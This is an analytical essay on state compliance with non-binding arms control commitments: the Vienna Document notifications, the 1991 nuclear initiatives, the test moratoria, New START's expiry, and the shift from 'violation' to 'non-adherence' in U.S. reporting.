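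On 3 February Belarus turned down a Latvian inspection, citing a rise in coronavirus infections. Five days later it announced Union Resolve, an exercise with Russia that was not in Belarus's calendar for the year and would start on 10 February. It invited observers only from Latvia and Lithuania, and only for the last three days. On 9 February Lithuania, on behalf of all three Baltic states, asked for an explanation under paragraph 16 and pointed out that Belarusian commanders had said almost their entire armed forces would take part.

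Belarus replied that Union Resolve was exempt from prior notice because it was a surprise exercise, and that it was in any case below the thresholds. If the exercise had been below the thresholds, Belarus would not have needed the exemption. The claim of surprise was implausible because Belarus had told other governments about the exercise, including its closing date, before it began. The State Department saw no evidence that the exercise was a surprise.

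Judging whether the forces exceeded the thresholds requires estimates of their troops and equipment. American analysts counted battalion tactical groups, the units of infantry, tanks and artillery in which the Russian army was then organised for combat. They assumed that each group had 750 soldiers, 10 tanks, 30 armoured combat vehicles and 18 artillery pieces. The department published this calculation for the forces near Belgorod and in Crimea, and the row for Belarus uses the same assumptions.

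| Russian force, February 2022 | Battalion groups | Troops | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Belarus | 19 | 14,250 | 190 | 570 | 342 |
| Near Belgorod, Russia | 22 | 16,500 | 220 | 660 | 396 |
| In Crimea | 18 | 13,500 | 180 | 540 | 324 |
| *Notice required from* | | *9,000* | *250* | *500* | *250* |
| *Observers required from* | | *13,000* | *300* | *500* | *250* |

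On these assumptions, each of the three forces exceeded the notification thresholds for soldiers, armoured vehicles and artillery. None reached the threshold for tanks, but reaching any one threshold is enough to require notification. The groups near Belgorod could have stayed below every threshold only if they had averaged no more than 409 soldiers, 22 armoured vehicles and 11 artillery pieces each. The department thought it very unlikely that almost 60 groups were all so far below strength.

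Even if the estimate is too high and each group had only 600 soldiers, the force in Belarus would have had 11,400, enough to require notice but too few to require observers on troop numbers alone. This is consistent with the department's statement that the force had exceeded the notification thresholds and "likely" exceeded those for observation.

Russia accepted a Latvian inspection near the border on 11 January, then cancelled it ten days later because of the pandemic. When Ukraine asked about the troops on 11 February, Russia answered that it was conducting no significant military activity that required it to provide information. It declined to meet Ukraine and then to attend the joint session that Ukraine called under paragraph 16. It invaded on 24 February and extended its pandemic pause on inspections the same day. In May it made the pause indefinite.

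The State Department understood Russia to be claiming that paragraph 16 covers only activity above the notification thresholds. That claim is wrong, because the paragraph refers to activity that is unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant and gives no numbers. This wording is useful because a government that splits its forces into units of 8,999 to stay below the threshold still owes its neighbours an explanation.

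Belarus's conduct is harder to judge. Poland, then chairing the OSCE, called a meeting on 14 February, which Russia did not attend. Belarus did, but gave no clear answers. The department treated this as a breach too, because it read the promise in paragraph 16 to "consult and cooperate" as a promise to do so in good faith. In 1987 Washington had complained of minimal performance but had not called it a violation. The difference is defensible because the Final Act listed the details that a notice had to contain, so a state that supplied them had done what it promised, while a state that attends a meeting but evades every question has hardly consulted the others.

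The procedure did not stop the invasion, and nobody could have expected it to. But it forced both governments either to refuse requests or to give explanations that soon proved false, and other states recorded the dates. The refusals were a warning, although the United States had already been warning publicly for weeks, based on its own intelligence.

### Four governments that stopped reporting

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, appears to be the latest compliance report available. It found that Russia, Armenia, the Kyrgyz Republic and Uzbekistan had not adhered to the Vienna Document. None of the four had sent its annual military data. The department now calls the breach of a political commitment "non-adherence".

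| State | Last data on its forces | Reason it gave | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | December 2021 | Others had suspended the document towards it | Statements at the OSCE; a demand that it end the war |
| Armenia | December 2019 | Conflict with Azerbaijan | Diplomatic contacts |
| Kyrgyz Republic | Data for January 2014 | None recorded | Offers of training and help |
| Uzbekistan | February 2003 | None recorded | Offers of training and help |

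These findings are easy to support, because every government that should have received a report can see that it is missing. American officials could also use public sources to show that some of the four had held exercises without filing notice. The Kyrgyz Republic hosted parts of three exercises by the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance that named the exercises in its own press releases. Uzbekistan trained with Indian troops near Termez for two weeks in April 2024. These governments apparently made no effort to hide the exercises and just didn't file the notices.

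Armenia has the most understandable reason for withholding data. The data it sends under the Vienna Document go to every participating state, including Azerbaijan, with which it has fought several times since the 1990s. Armenia describes withholding them as self-defence, but each year it formally announces only a delay of unspecified length. The State Department records this explanation and still finds a breach. It also notes that Azerbaijan kept all its commitments in 2024, so the conflict had not made reporting impossible for both sides. But Azerbaijan had won the most recent fighting, so disclosing its forces was less risky for it than for Armenia.

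In 2020 Armenia also announced that it could not accept Turkish inspectors. In its report on 2022, the department treated this as a question about Armenia's future conduct, not yet as a concern about adherence. A state can announce that it will break a promise some time before breaking it.

Lack of capacity may explain the Kyrgyz case. Kyrgyzstan has lost its connection to the OSCE's communication network, over which states send their notices, and it has never submitted a substantive calendar or defence plan. But it sent data until 2014, so it had the capacity to do that much at least until then.

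A lack of capacity is a weaker explanation for Uzbekistan, which has sent nothing for more than twenty years but can organise an exercise with a foreign army. American officials proposed a work plan with milestones and offered a group of experts to deal with "any technical barriers", which suggests they did not know whether there were any. Low priority seems as likely a cause as a shortage of skills, and training will not do much to raise the priority.

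The offers of help have had mixed results. American delegations discussed the problem with both governments in 2022, but two years later the department made nearly the same findings about them. Turkmenistan did better. It submitted its annual reports for 2024, accepted every inspection, including one led by Lithuania with American inspectors, and said it intended to meet its remaining commitments. Azerbaijan had failed to announce any major exercise in 2022, received an American offer of help that December, and had a clean record in 2024. The department does not show that its outreach caused either improvement, but a reminder may have been enough, since neither government had much reason to keep its exercises secret.

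### Russia's argument that others stopped first

On 15 January 2024 Russia wrote to the chair of the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, the body responsible for the Vienna Document, to say that it would not supply data for that year. Its stated reason was that several states had suspended their own implementation towards Russia. Those states had cited the invasion of Ukraine.

The argument has some force, because the exchange of military data is reciprocal and a government that receives nothing has less reason to send anything. The State Department does not name the states that suspended or consider whether they were themselves failing to adhere, and it made no finding against them. It also gives no dates for the suspensions. Russia had already missed the December 2022 exchange, so the report does not show who first withheld annual data.

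But Russia also withheld its data from states that had continued to send it theirs, which reciprocity cannot justify. And it had broken the rules on notice, observers and consultation in February 2022, before any state could have cited the full-scale invasion as a reason for suspending. Even the data it supplied for 2022 omitted two types of combat aircraft, one type of attack helicopter, and its forces in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it occupies.

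Past Soviet and Russian conduct suggests that reporting becomes less reliable when relations worsen. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Christopher Ford (2020), then the assistant secretary of state responsible for the subject, reviewed 35 years of American findings. He argued that Moscow's compliance improved as tension eased after the Cold War, then worsened as tension returned. He was summarising his own government's accusations, which may also have varied with the tension. Still, a measure meant to calm a crisis is of limited use if states abandon it whenever relations deteriorate.

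The American response to Russia was almost entirely verbal. Officials made statements at the OSCE, and the department wrote that Russia's return to full adherence must begin with an end to its invasion and occupation of Ukraine. But leaving Ukraine and resuming the annual reports are separate steps, and Russia could take either without the other. Belarus is in a similar position. The department had no complaint about its conduct in 2024 but listed its 2022 failures as unresolved, without explaining what would resolve them.

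The Vienna Document was still formally in effect at the end of 2024. Russia had not fully withdrawn and still sent quarterly summary messages, although they contained nothing of substance. On-site checks had become less frequent. Armenia, Poland, Russia and Tajikistan still formally maintained pandemic pauses, although Poland and Tajikistan allowed some visits. No state asked to inspect in Armenia, Poland or Russia that year. In 2022, the department had called Russia's use of the pandemic as a justification unconvincing. It reported the Polish pause without criticism and added that Poland had voluntarily hosted observers at one of its exercises.

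Redrafting had worked at Stockholm, but it has been blocked since the war in Ukraine began in 2014. Western governments tried to strengthen the Vienna Document in 2016 and 2018, while Russian negotiators wanted states to carry out the 2011 version and its later additions without changes. The OSCE decides by consensus, so any amendment on surprise drills or divided exercises needs Russia's agreement.

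## Do states keep arms limits that no treaty enforces?

The Vienna Document mostly commits governments to sharing information. Governments have also promised, without a treaty in force, to destroy nuclear weapons, stop testing them and cap their numbers. A state that secretly breaks such a promise can gain a military advantage.

### The speeches of 1991 and 1992

In the autumn of 1991, Bush and Gorbachev made parallel announcements that became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The initiatives mainly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. Bush promised to eliminate all American ground-launched short-range weapons and to take tactical weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but invited it to do the same.

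Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles. He also promised to put naval and air-defence warheads into central storage and destroy some of them. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, whose government had taken over the Soviet pledges, promised to eliminate a third of the sea-based warheads, half of those for air defence and half of those carried by aircraft.

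No one outside Moscow could convert these fractions into warhead counts, because the Soviet Union had never published its total. Outside estimates for 1991 run from about 12,000 tactical warheads to nearly 22,000. The American numbers were smaller and better known. According to estimates from the time, Bush gave up about 2,150 ground-launched weapons, mostly artillery shells, and removed about 500 weapons from ships and submarines.

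The two governments also never defined terms such as "eliminate" and "withdraw", and set up no inspections. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent and moved the rest to central storage on its own territory. If so, it had removed between 9,000 and 16,500 warheads. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists cites an official American estimate that Russia had up to 2,000 such weapons left, which would be a deeper cut of 83 to 91 percent.

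In 2020 the U.S. State Department found that Russia was not adhering to all of its pledges. It accepted that Russia had consolidated its warheads and had probably made the overall cuts it declared. But it said that Russia's ground forces, which were supposed to have no nuclear warheads left, still had nuclear mines and warheads for two short-range missiles, the SS-21 and the newer SS-26 Iskander.

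Russian officers supplied much of the public evidence. The commander of the missile troops and artillery told the Russian press in 2003 that his men still trained to carry out nuclear strikes. Two years later a Russian general told American officials that he could not say Russia would carry out all of its pledges. In 2019 the defence ministry described the Iskander on its website as able to carry a nuclear warhead.

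That last item is weak evidence by itself, because Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to eliminate warheads, not the missiles that could carry them. But an army doesn't usually train for nuclear strikes without nuclear warheads, so the finding is probably right. Russia replied in 2018 that it had put its remaining weapons in storage, which did not really answer the finding, because it had promised to destroy the ones belonging to the ground forces. Putin's statement in 2023 that Russia had deployed tactical weapons in Belarus is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they were all in storage at home.

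The Federation objected that the department had played down the main point, that Russia had kept most of its promises. It also said that a nuclear cruise missile the United States was planning for its navy would violate Bush's pledge. Developing the missile does not break a promise to remove weapons from ships, but putting it on attack submarines would. Congress has since required the programme, and deployment is due in the 2030s.

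The State Department first complained publicly in 2004, but in 2020 it reported that the two governments had not discussed the matter substantively since the mid-2000s. The speeches had not set up a commission where either government could raise it.

### What counts as a nuclear test?

By September 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had each declared a moratorium on nuclear testing. That month they signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have not done so, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

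The moratoria on nuclear testing have an excellent record for large explosions. Countries have conducted more than 2,000 tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out the known tests in that period.

The dispute is about very small explosions. To study how a bomb's plutonium behaves, scientists can compress it with ordinary explosives. If the amount or the compression is low enough, the chain reaction dies out, and the experiment is called subcritical. If the reaction sustains itself, even briefly, the experiment is supercritical, though it may still release very little energy.

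The United States has promised not to conduct any supercritical test and calls this the "zero-yield" standard. Britain and France apply the same standard. Russia and China also said during the treaty negotiations that the ban would be "zero-yield", but the five governments never wrote down what the phrase meant, and the treaty does not define "nuclear explosion".

The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which is in force between the United States and Russia, uses a different definition. It defines an explosion as the release of nuclear energy from the container around the device. The State Department interprets this to mean that the container has to break open.

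| Experiment | American "zero-yield" standard | Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | Allowed | Not a test |
| Supercritical, in a container that holds | Breach | Allowed without notice |
| Supercritical, breaking the container | Breach | Allowed up to 150 kilotons, with notice |

A Russian laboratory that ran the experiment in the middle row would break the American version of the moratorium but comply with the treaty. Whether it would break Russia's own promise depends on what Russia meant by "zero-yield" in 1996.

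The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* considers the scope of the treaty and the moratoria well established. The public statements of the 1990s support that view, and a government that called the ban "zero-yield" can't easily claim later that it meant to allow small tests. But diplomats from the five countries have since tried to agree on definitions and failed, which suggests that at least one of them wants to leave the scope unsettled.

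### The charges against Russia and China

In May 2019, the director of the Pentagon's intelligence agency publicly raised doubts about Russian and Chinese testing. That August, the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The department did not say these were explosions.

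The department was firmer on Russia in its 2020 report, finding that some Russian experiments since 1996 had produced a nuclear yield and did not meet the American standard. But it also said that it did not know how many supercritical experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. It put the evidence in a classified annex.

It reported only a concern about China, citing heavy digging at the Lop Nur test site, containers for explosive experiments, possible preparations for year-round work there, and interruptions in the data that Chinese stations send to the test ban treaty's monitoring network. The department conceded "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, corrected news stories that said the United States had accused China of secret nuclear tests.

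The Federation of American Scientists complained that the department had offered no public proof, and that people who wanted the United States to resume testing were already using the claims as evidence of cheating. Russia and China denied the claims. The report published in 2025 contained no new charges about the moratoria but kept the old concerns.

The argument became much more serious in late October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion, and some listeners thought Trump was talking about missiles.

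On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. He repeated the charge that Russia had conducted supercritical tests.

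Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a magnitude 2.75 seismic event had occurred near Lop Nur on the day of the alleged test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from a Japanese research institute. A station in eastern Kazakhstan had recorded two small shocks 12 seconds apart. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explained that such a pair can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from ordinary earthquakes.

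The signal is hard to interpret because explosions of very different sizes could have produced it. For hard rock at the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists relate magnitude *m* to yield *Y* in kilotons by *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*. A magnitude of 2.75 gives about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5 tons of TNT. Full decoupling can weaken a signal by a factor of about 70, so the same shock could come from an explosion of nearly 400 tons. The formula is less reliable for another site and so small an event, but this rough calculation shows that the signal is consistent with both the American claim and a few tons of ordinary explosive.

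Other checks did not settle whether China had conducted a nuclear test. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with one, according to Batool's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared satellite photographs taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. The comparison was inconclusive, and the test could have taken place outside the area photographed. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government had confirmed the charge by mid-February.

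The network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more, and decoupling raises that threshold, so its failure to detect a test is not strong evidence that there was none. The promise is also least clear for the explosions that are hardest to detect. Both weaknesses make it easier for a government to cheat and harder for an honest one to clear itself.

China has more to gain from small tests than the others. It is known to have conducted only 45 nuclear tests, between 1964 and 1996, while the United States conducted more than a thousand, so China has less data for designing new warheads. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by the German research institute SWP, uses this to argue against an American return to testing, since Russia and China would benefit more than the United States if everyone resumed.

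The administration has drawn the opposite conclusion. DiNanno told Congress in March that the United States was preparing to resume underground tests (The Washington Times, 2026). Yeaw defended the preparations again in August.

The United States has also looked for better ways to monitor nuclear testing. According to Kommersant's *WSJ*, the Wall Street Journal reported in September on confidential talks in which American officials proposed using radiation and seismic sensors to monitor Chinese testing. The United States then blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear blast and learn what one looks like from a distance (Trevithick (2026), *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*), though this would have been more useful before the accusation.

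### New START without the treaty

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year and count the warheads on a missile they chose. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, though Russian officials said they would keep to the central limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Until the treaty expired, it therefore regarded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads as legally binding on Russia, while Russia regarded it as voluntary. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data and refusing inspections, but says it stayed within the limits.

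The pandemic had already stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, gave 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. It could not determine that Russia had complied throughout. This judgment is plausible, because one submarine returning from repairs with loaded missiles could put Russia over the limit. But it reflects the limits of American knowledge more than evidence of a breach, and any excess had little military importance.

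In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to restore inspections. Trump at first said the offer sounded like a good idea. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" rather than extend the old one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The next day DiNanno said the old limits had failed to curb Russia's arsenal and left out China's fast-growing one (The Washington Times, 2026).

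The Senate was probably not the obstacle. In 2010 it had insisted that further arms reduction agreements take the form of treaties, but that did not rule out a political commitment.

It is unclear what, if anything, the two governments have promised each other since. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 11 February Russian officials said they would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. Yet in October Kommersant wrote, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, that the two countries no longer had even a tacit understanding on arms control, and Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, still described the September offer as unanswered. If the handshake deal ever existed, it had evidently lapsed.

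Each government blames the other for the lack of talks. Russia's envoy in Geneva said Washington had let the treaty lapse because it wanted to use its spare nuclear capacity, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). Both countries have reserve warheads that they could load onto existing missiles. Washington proposed wider talks, but in the spring China said it had no interest, and Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the conditions for serious dialogue were lacking (Arms Control Association, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026).

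On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) records. A promise of dialogue is a much weaker commitment than a limit on the number of nuclear weapons.

Outsiders can't tell whether either country has exceeded 1,550 deployed warheads since February. Russia would also struggle to tell whether its own condition still held, because the United States could add warheads to its missiles inside closed silos and submarines. The United States has made no promise to keep the limits, so it could exceed them without a breach.

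### What made the promises easier or harder to keep?

| | Tactical weapons | Nuclear tests | New START limits after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Categories and fractions of a secret total | Clear for large explosions, disputed for tiny ones | Exact numbers and detailed counting rules |
| Reciprocity | Bush set no condition; Gorbachev and Yeltsin followed | Separate declarations | Russia's promise depends on American restraint; Washington made none |
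| Checking | Intelligence and public statements | Worldwide network, weak below about 500 tons | Satellites for launchers, little for warheads |
| Record | Large cuts; Russia probably kept some banned warheads | No known large test by the five since 1996; small ones disputed | Unknown |

Making a promise precise helped less than one might expect. The New START limit is the most precise of these promises but currently the hardest to check. States have kept the testing moratoria best where a breach would be obvious, since any country's seismologists can detect a large explosion.

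Reciprocity started the cuts of 1991 but did not sustain all of them. Gorbachev answered Bush within days, but by the early 2000s Russian generals wanted tactical nuclear weapons to offset NATO's larger conventional forces and China's presence on their border. The United States had already destroyed its own ground-launched weapons, so it had few cuts left to withhold in response.

Russia might not have kept the pledge even if it had been legally binding. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which was binding and included years of inspections, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States found that Russia had violated it by developing a banned cruise missile. Russia thus apparently broke a legal obligation and a political commitment about similar weapons at about the same time.

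### Do states keep binding promises better?

*Commitment and Compliance* (2000), edited by the law professor Dinah Shelton, is the best-known comparative work on non-binding norms. It covers the environment, trade and finance, human rights and arms control. Its contributors found that states often complied with these norms, in some cases about as well as with treaties. A norm's content, the interests behind it and whether anyone monitored it seemed to matter as much as its legal form. The effect of legal form was hard to isolate, however, because most non-binding norms operate alongside binding ones. For example, the five countries that declared the testing moratoria also signed a treaty.

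In a 1998 collection on environmental agreements, David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff also found that governments complied with most binding commitments, but largely because they had agreed only to what they already knew they could do. Some non-binding commitments achieved more. In 1987, for example, the countries around the North Sea made a political promise to halve several kinds of pollution by 1995, a promise that most would probably not have accepted as law.

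Compliance rates are a poor measure of whether a promise works, because some promises are harder to keep than others. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them.

The best attempt to address this selection problem comes from research on monetary policy. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted a legal duty under International Monetary Fund rules not to restrict current payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that those countries were already different before they accepted the duty. Much of the apparent effect disappeared when she accounted for their reasons for signing up. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins reanalysed the data by comparing similar countries and still found an effect. These researchers had data on well over a hundred countries, whereas arms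 control has only a handful of cases, mostly involving the same two governments.

Selection could also bias the comparison in either direction. States may choose the political form for promises that are easy to keep. Bush's advisers already saw nuclear artillery in Europe as a burden, and Gorbachev had urgent reasons to bring warheads home from republics that were about to leave the Soviet Union. After more than a thousand nuclear explosions, the United States could stop testing without giving up much. But states may also choose the political form because a promise is hard to keep and they want a way out, which Russia's conditional pledge on the New START limits provides. Neither the large cuts of the 1990s nor the warheads that Russia kept can therefore show whether political commitments work as well as treaties.

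## Is breaking a political commitment noncompliance, and what may the other side do?

In 1984 the Reagan administration called the incomplete Soviet notice of the Zapad-81 exercise a violation. The United States would call the same omission "non-adherence" today, because it now uses "violation" only for breaches of law. The distinction raises the practical question of what other governments may do when a state breaks a promise that was never legally binding.

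### Can a state violate a promise that is not law?

The French lawyer Prosper Weil defended a sharp line between legal and non-legal commitments in "Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?" (1983). In his view, breaking a promise that was not legally binding could not make a state responsible under international law.

Weil was right about courts and compensation. But governments accused of breaking a political commitment seldom reply that it didn't bind them. In 2022 Belarus argued that the Vienna Document exempted its exercise, not that the document had no force. When the United States questioned Russian nuclear experiments in April 2020, Ryabkov referred to "our obligations stemming from our unilateral moratorium" and denied any departure from them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*.

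In "The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements" (1977), the American lawyer Oscar Schachter accepted that a state that breaks a nonbinding agreement owes no reparation and that nobody can take it to court. But he argued that the state still isn't free to act as if there were no agreement. In his view, once governments have exchanged promises on a subject, each is entitled to raise the other's conduct, even if that conduct was previously the other's own affair.

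Schachter's account fits the cases well. After Helsinki, Moscow had to answer questions about the size of exercises on its own soil, which it could previously treat as an internal matter. The account is less helpful on what follows a breach, because "political consequences" can mean almost anything. Soviet breaches helped Reagan to abandon SALT II, whereas Uzbekistan has sent no military data for more than twenty years and has received offers of training.

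Other writers think the line between law and politics is a matter of degree. In "The Concept of Legalization" (2000), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues rated agreements on three scales: how strongly they bind, how precise they are, and how far they let a third party interpret them and settle disputes. These scales describe agreements better than a simple division into legal and political, since SALT II kept its detailed rules after it had lost any legal force.

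The end of New START is a hard test for this view. On 4 February 2026 the United States regarded the limit of 1,550 warheads as legally binding on Russia. Two days later the weapons were the same and both governments still knew the limit, but neither could accuse the other of a legal breach for exceeding it. Legal remedies ended with the treaty rather than weakening gradually. Schachter's position therefore holds up best, although the scales are useful for judging how firm a political promise was to begin with.

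### From "violation" to "non-adherence"

American officials used "adherence" and "compliance" together long before they gave the words separate meanings. Both appear in the title of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1997). In 2005 the U.S. State Department still wrote of countries "violating their obligations or commitments".

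In 2011 the U.S. State Department used "adherence" and "compliance" in nearly the reverse of today's senses. It assessed "adherence to obligations" and, separately, "compliance with commitments made less formally". Its July 2014 report still used the phrase "adherence to obligations". The department's *2015 Report on Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control* found Iran in violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but said that Iran had "fulfilled the commitments" of an interim nuclear deal. Because Iran had kept that deal, the wording does not show what the department would have called a breach of it.

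By April 2019, the U.S. State Department had said explicitly that a country that breaks a politically binding commitment is "not adhering" to it rather than "violating" it. This change in wording probably came between mid-2014 and early 2019. The department at first applied the rule only "in general" and kept that qualifier in 2023. In April 2025 it dropped the qualifier and added a separate term for suspected breaches of political commitments.

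| | Legal obligation | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Breach found | Violation, or non-compliance | Non-adherence |
| Breach suspected but not established | Compliance concern | Adherence concern |

Reagan's 1984 fact sheet gave the same information in longer phrases, such as "probable violation of a political commitment". But people shortened these phrases, as Reagan did in his covering message, and readers could no longer tell how certain the finding was or what kind of promise was involved. Such shortening is harder when each kind of promise has its own word.

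The department says it considers "similar factors" for legal and political commitments. For a legal obligation, these are its exact wording, intelligence, inspections, public sources, diplomatic contacts and whatever the accused state says in its defence. The department interprets legal obligations "in accordance with international law", but does not say how it interprets political ones. That omission would have mattered in the 1980s, when the whole dispute could depend on what it meant not to "undercut" a treaty.

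### North Korea's two kinds of breach

In its 2025 finding on North Korea, the U.S. State Department used different terms for breaches of legal obligations and breaches of political commitments. It found that North Korea "was in violation" of two articles of the NPT when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and that it is still in violation of its duty to accept nuclear inspections. It also found that North Korea is "not adhering" to three political texts: the 1994 Agreed Framework, a 2005 joint statement from six-country talks, and the statement that Kim Jong Un and Trump signed in Singapore in 2018.

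In 1994 North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium reactors in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. In 2005 it promised to abandon its nuclear weapons, and in 2018 to "work toward" denuclearisation. The evidence that it broke these commitments is strong and mostly public. In September 2024 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a uranium enrichment plant. International inspectors, who monitor the country from outside, reported that the Yongbyon reactor had stopped for about two months that year, long enough to replace its fuel. Spent fuel can yield plutonium for weapons.

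In 2005, the U.S. State Department used the word "violated" for both the Agreed Framework and the NPT when it listed agreements that North Korea had breached. The department's newer finding is more precise about the law but not about timing. The department limits the NPT charge to the period before North Korea withdrew, because withdrawal normally ends a treaty's obligations, though not responsibility for earlier breaches. It states the Agreed Framework charge in the present tense.

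That arrangement collapsed in the winter of 2002-03. The United States and its partners stopped supplying fuel oil after confronting North Korea over secret enrichment, and North Korea restarted its reactor. It is hard to see what adhering to the 1994 bargain would have involved in 2024. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a treaty does not end just because both sides break it, but no such rule keeps a political bargain in force. If the department thinks the 1994 bargain ended, it has never explained when.

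Neither word measures how dangerous the conduct is. Failing to declare a small amount of nuclear material could be a violation, while building a bomb in breach of a political promise alone would be non-adherence. (North Korea's weapons programme is also illegal under Security Council resolutions.)

### Do softer words hide serious breaches?

Ford, who oversaw this reporting, explained in 2020 that a state can be in noncompliance with a treaty but "merely in non-adherence" to a political commitment. His "merely" suggests that the new term also means a less serious breach.

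The department's conservative critics objected more to vagueness and silence than to the word itself. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted a return to the standard of 2005, when the report was about three times as long. They also complained that Syria had avoided a finding under the Biological Weapons Convention by not ratifying it. In 2011 the department had said that it did not formally assess Egypt's compliance because Egypt had only signed the convention. Later administrations thus took a considerably narrower view than the Reagan administration, which had charged the Soviet Union with violations under two treaties that neither country had ratified.

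Three years later Dodge (2015), in *State Department Is Misleading Americans About Russia's Treaty Violations*, criticised the department for its silence on Russia's political commitments to eliminate tactical nuclear weapons. She also noted that it had not decided whether Russia was keeping its commitments under the Vienna Document, which was the critics' best example. According to Ford, the department described Russia's record under that document from 2015 as "selective implementation", even though Russia gave grounds he called implausible for not announcing exercises of as many as 100,000 troops. "Selective implementation" is much softer than "non-adherence", because the department can use it to describe a breach without concluding that Russia committed one.

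The most embarrassing omission concerned a legal obligation, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American officials raised a suspected breach with Russia in May 2013, but the public compliance report that July recorded no issue under the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the 2013 Arms Control Compliance Report* (2013) reasonably found "no obvious basis" in that report for a congressional committee's charge that Russia was in active noncompliance. The State Department found a violation a year later. Secrecy had hidden the problem, and harsher language for political commitments would have made no difference.

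In 2020, by contrast, the Federation of American Scientists thought that the Trump administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties, and that other countries would doubt a document that always listed the United States as fully compliant.

### What a breach of law adds

Under rules that the International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state that breaks a legal obligation must stop and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or acknowledging the wrong.

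Arms control has few examples, and the nearest is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Ford recounts that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, eventually admitted that it was "a clear violation" of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and that by 1991 the Soviets had begun to dismantle it. Rather than sue for reparation, Washington had told Moscow that it would conclude no new strategic arms agreements until the radar was dealt with. It could have applied the same pressure over a political commitment.

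The injured state may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful but are allowed in response to another state's unlawful act. It must normally first call on the other state to comply. Countermeasures may not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and must, as far as possible, allow the injured state to resume performing its own obligations later.

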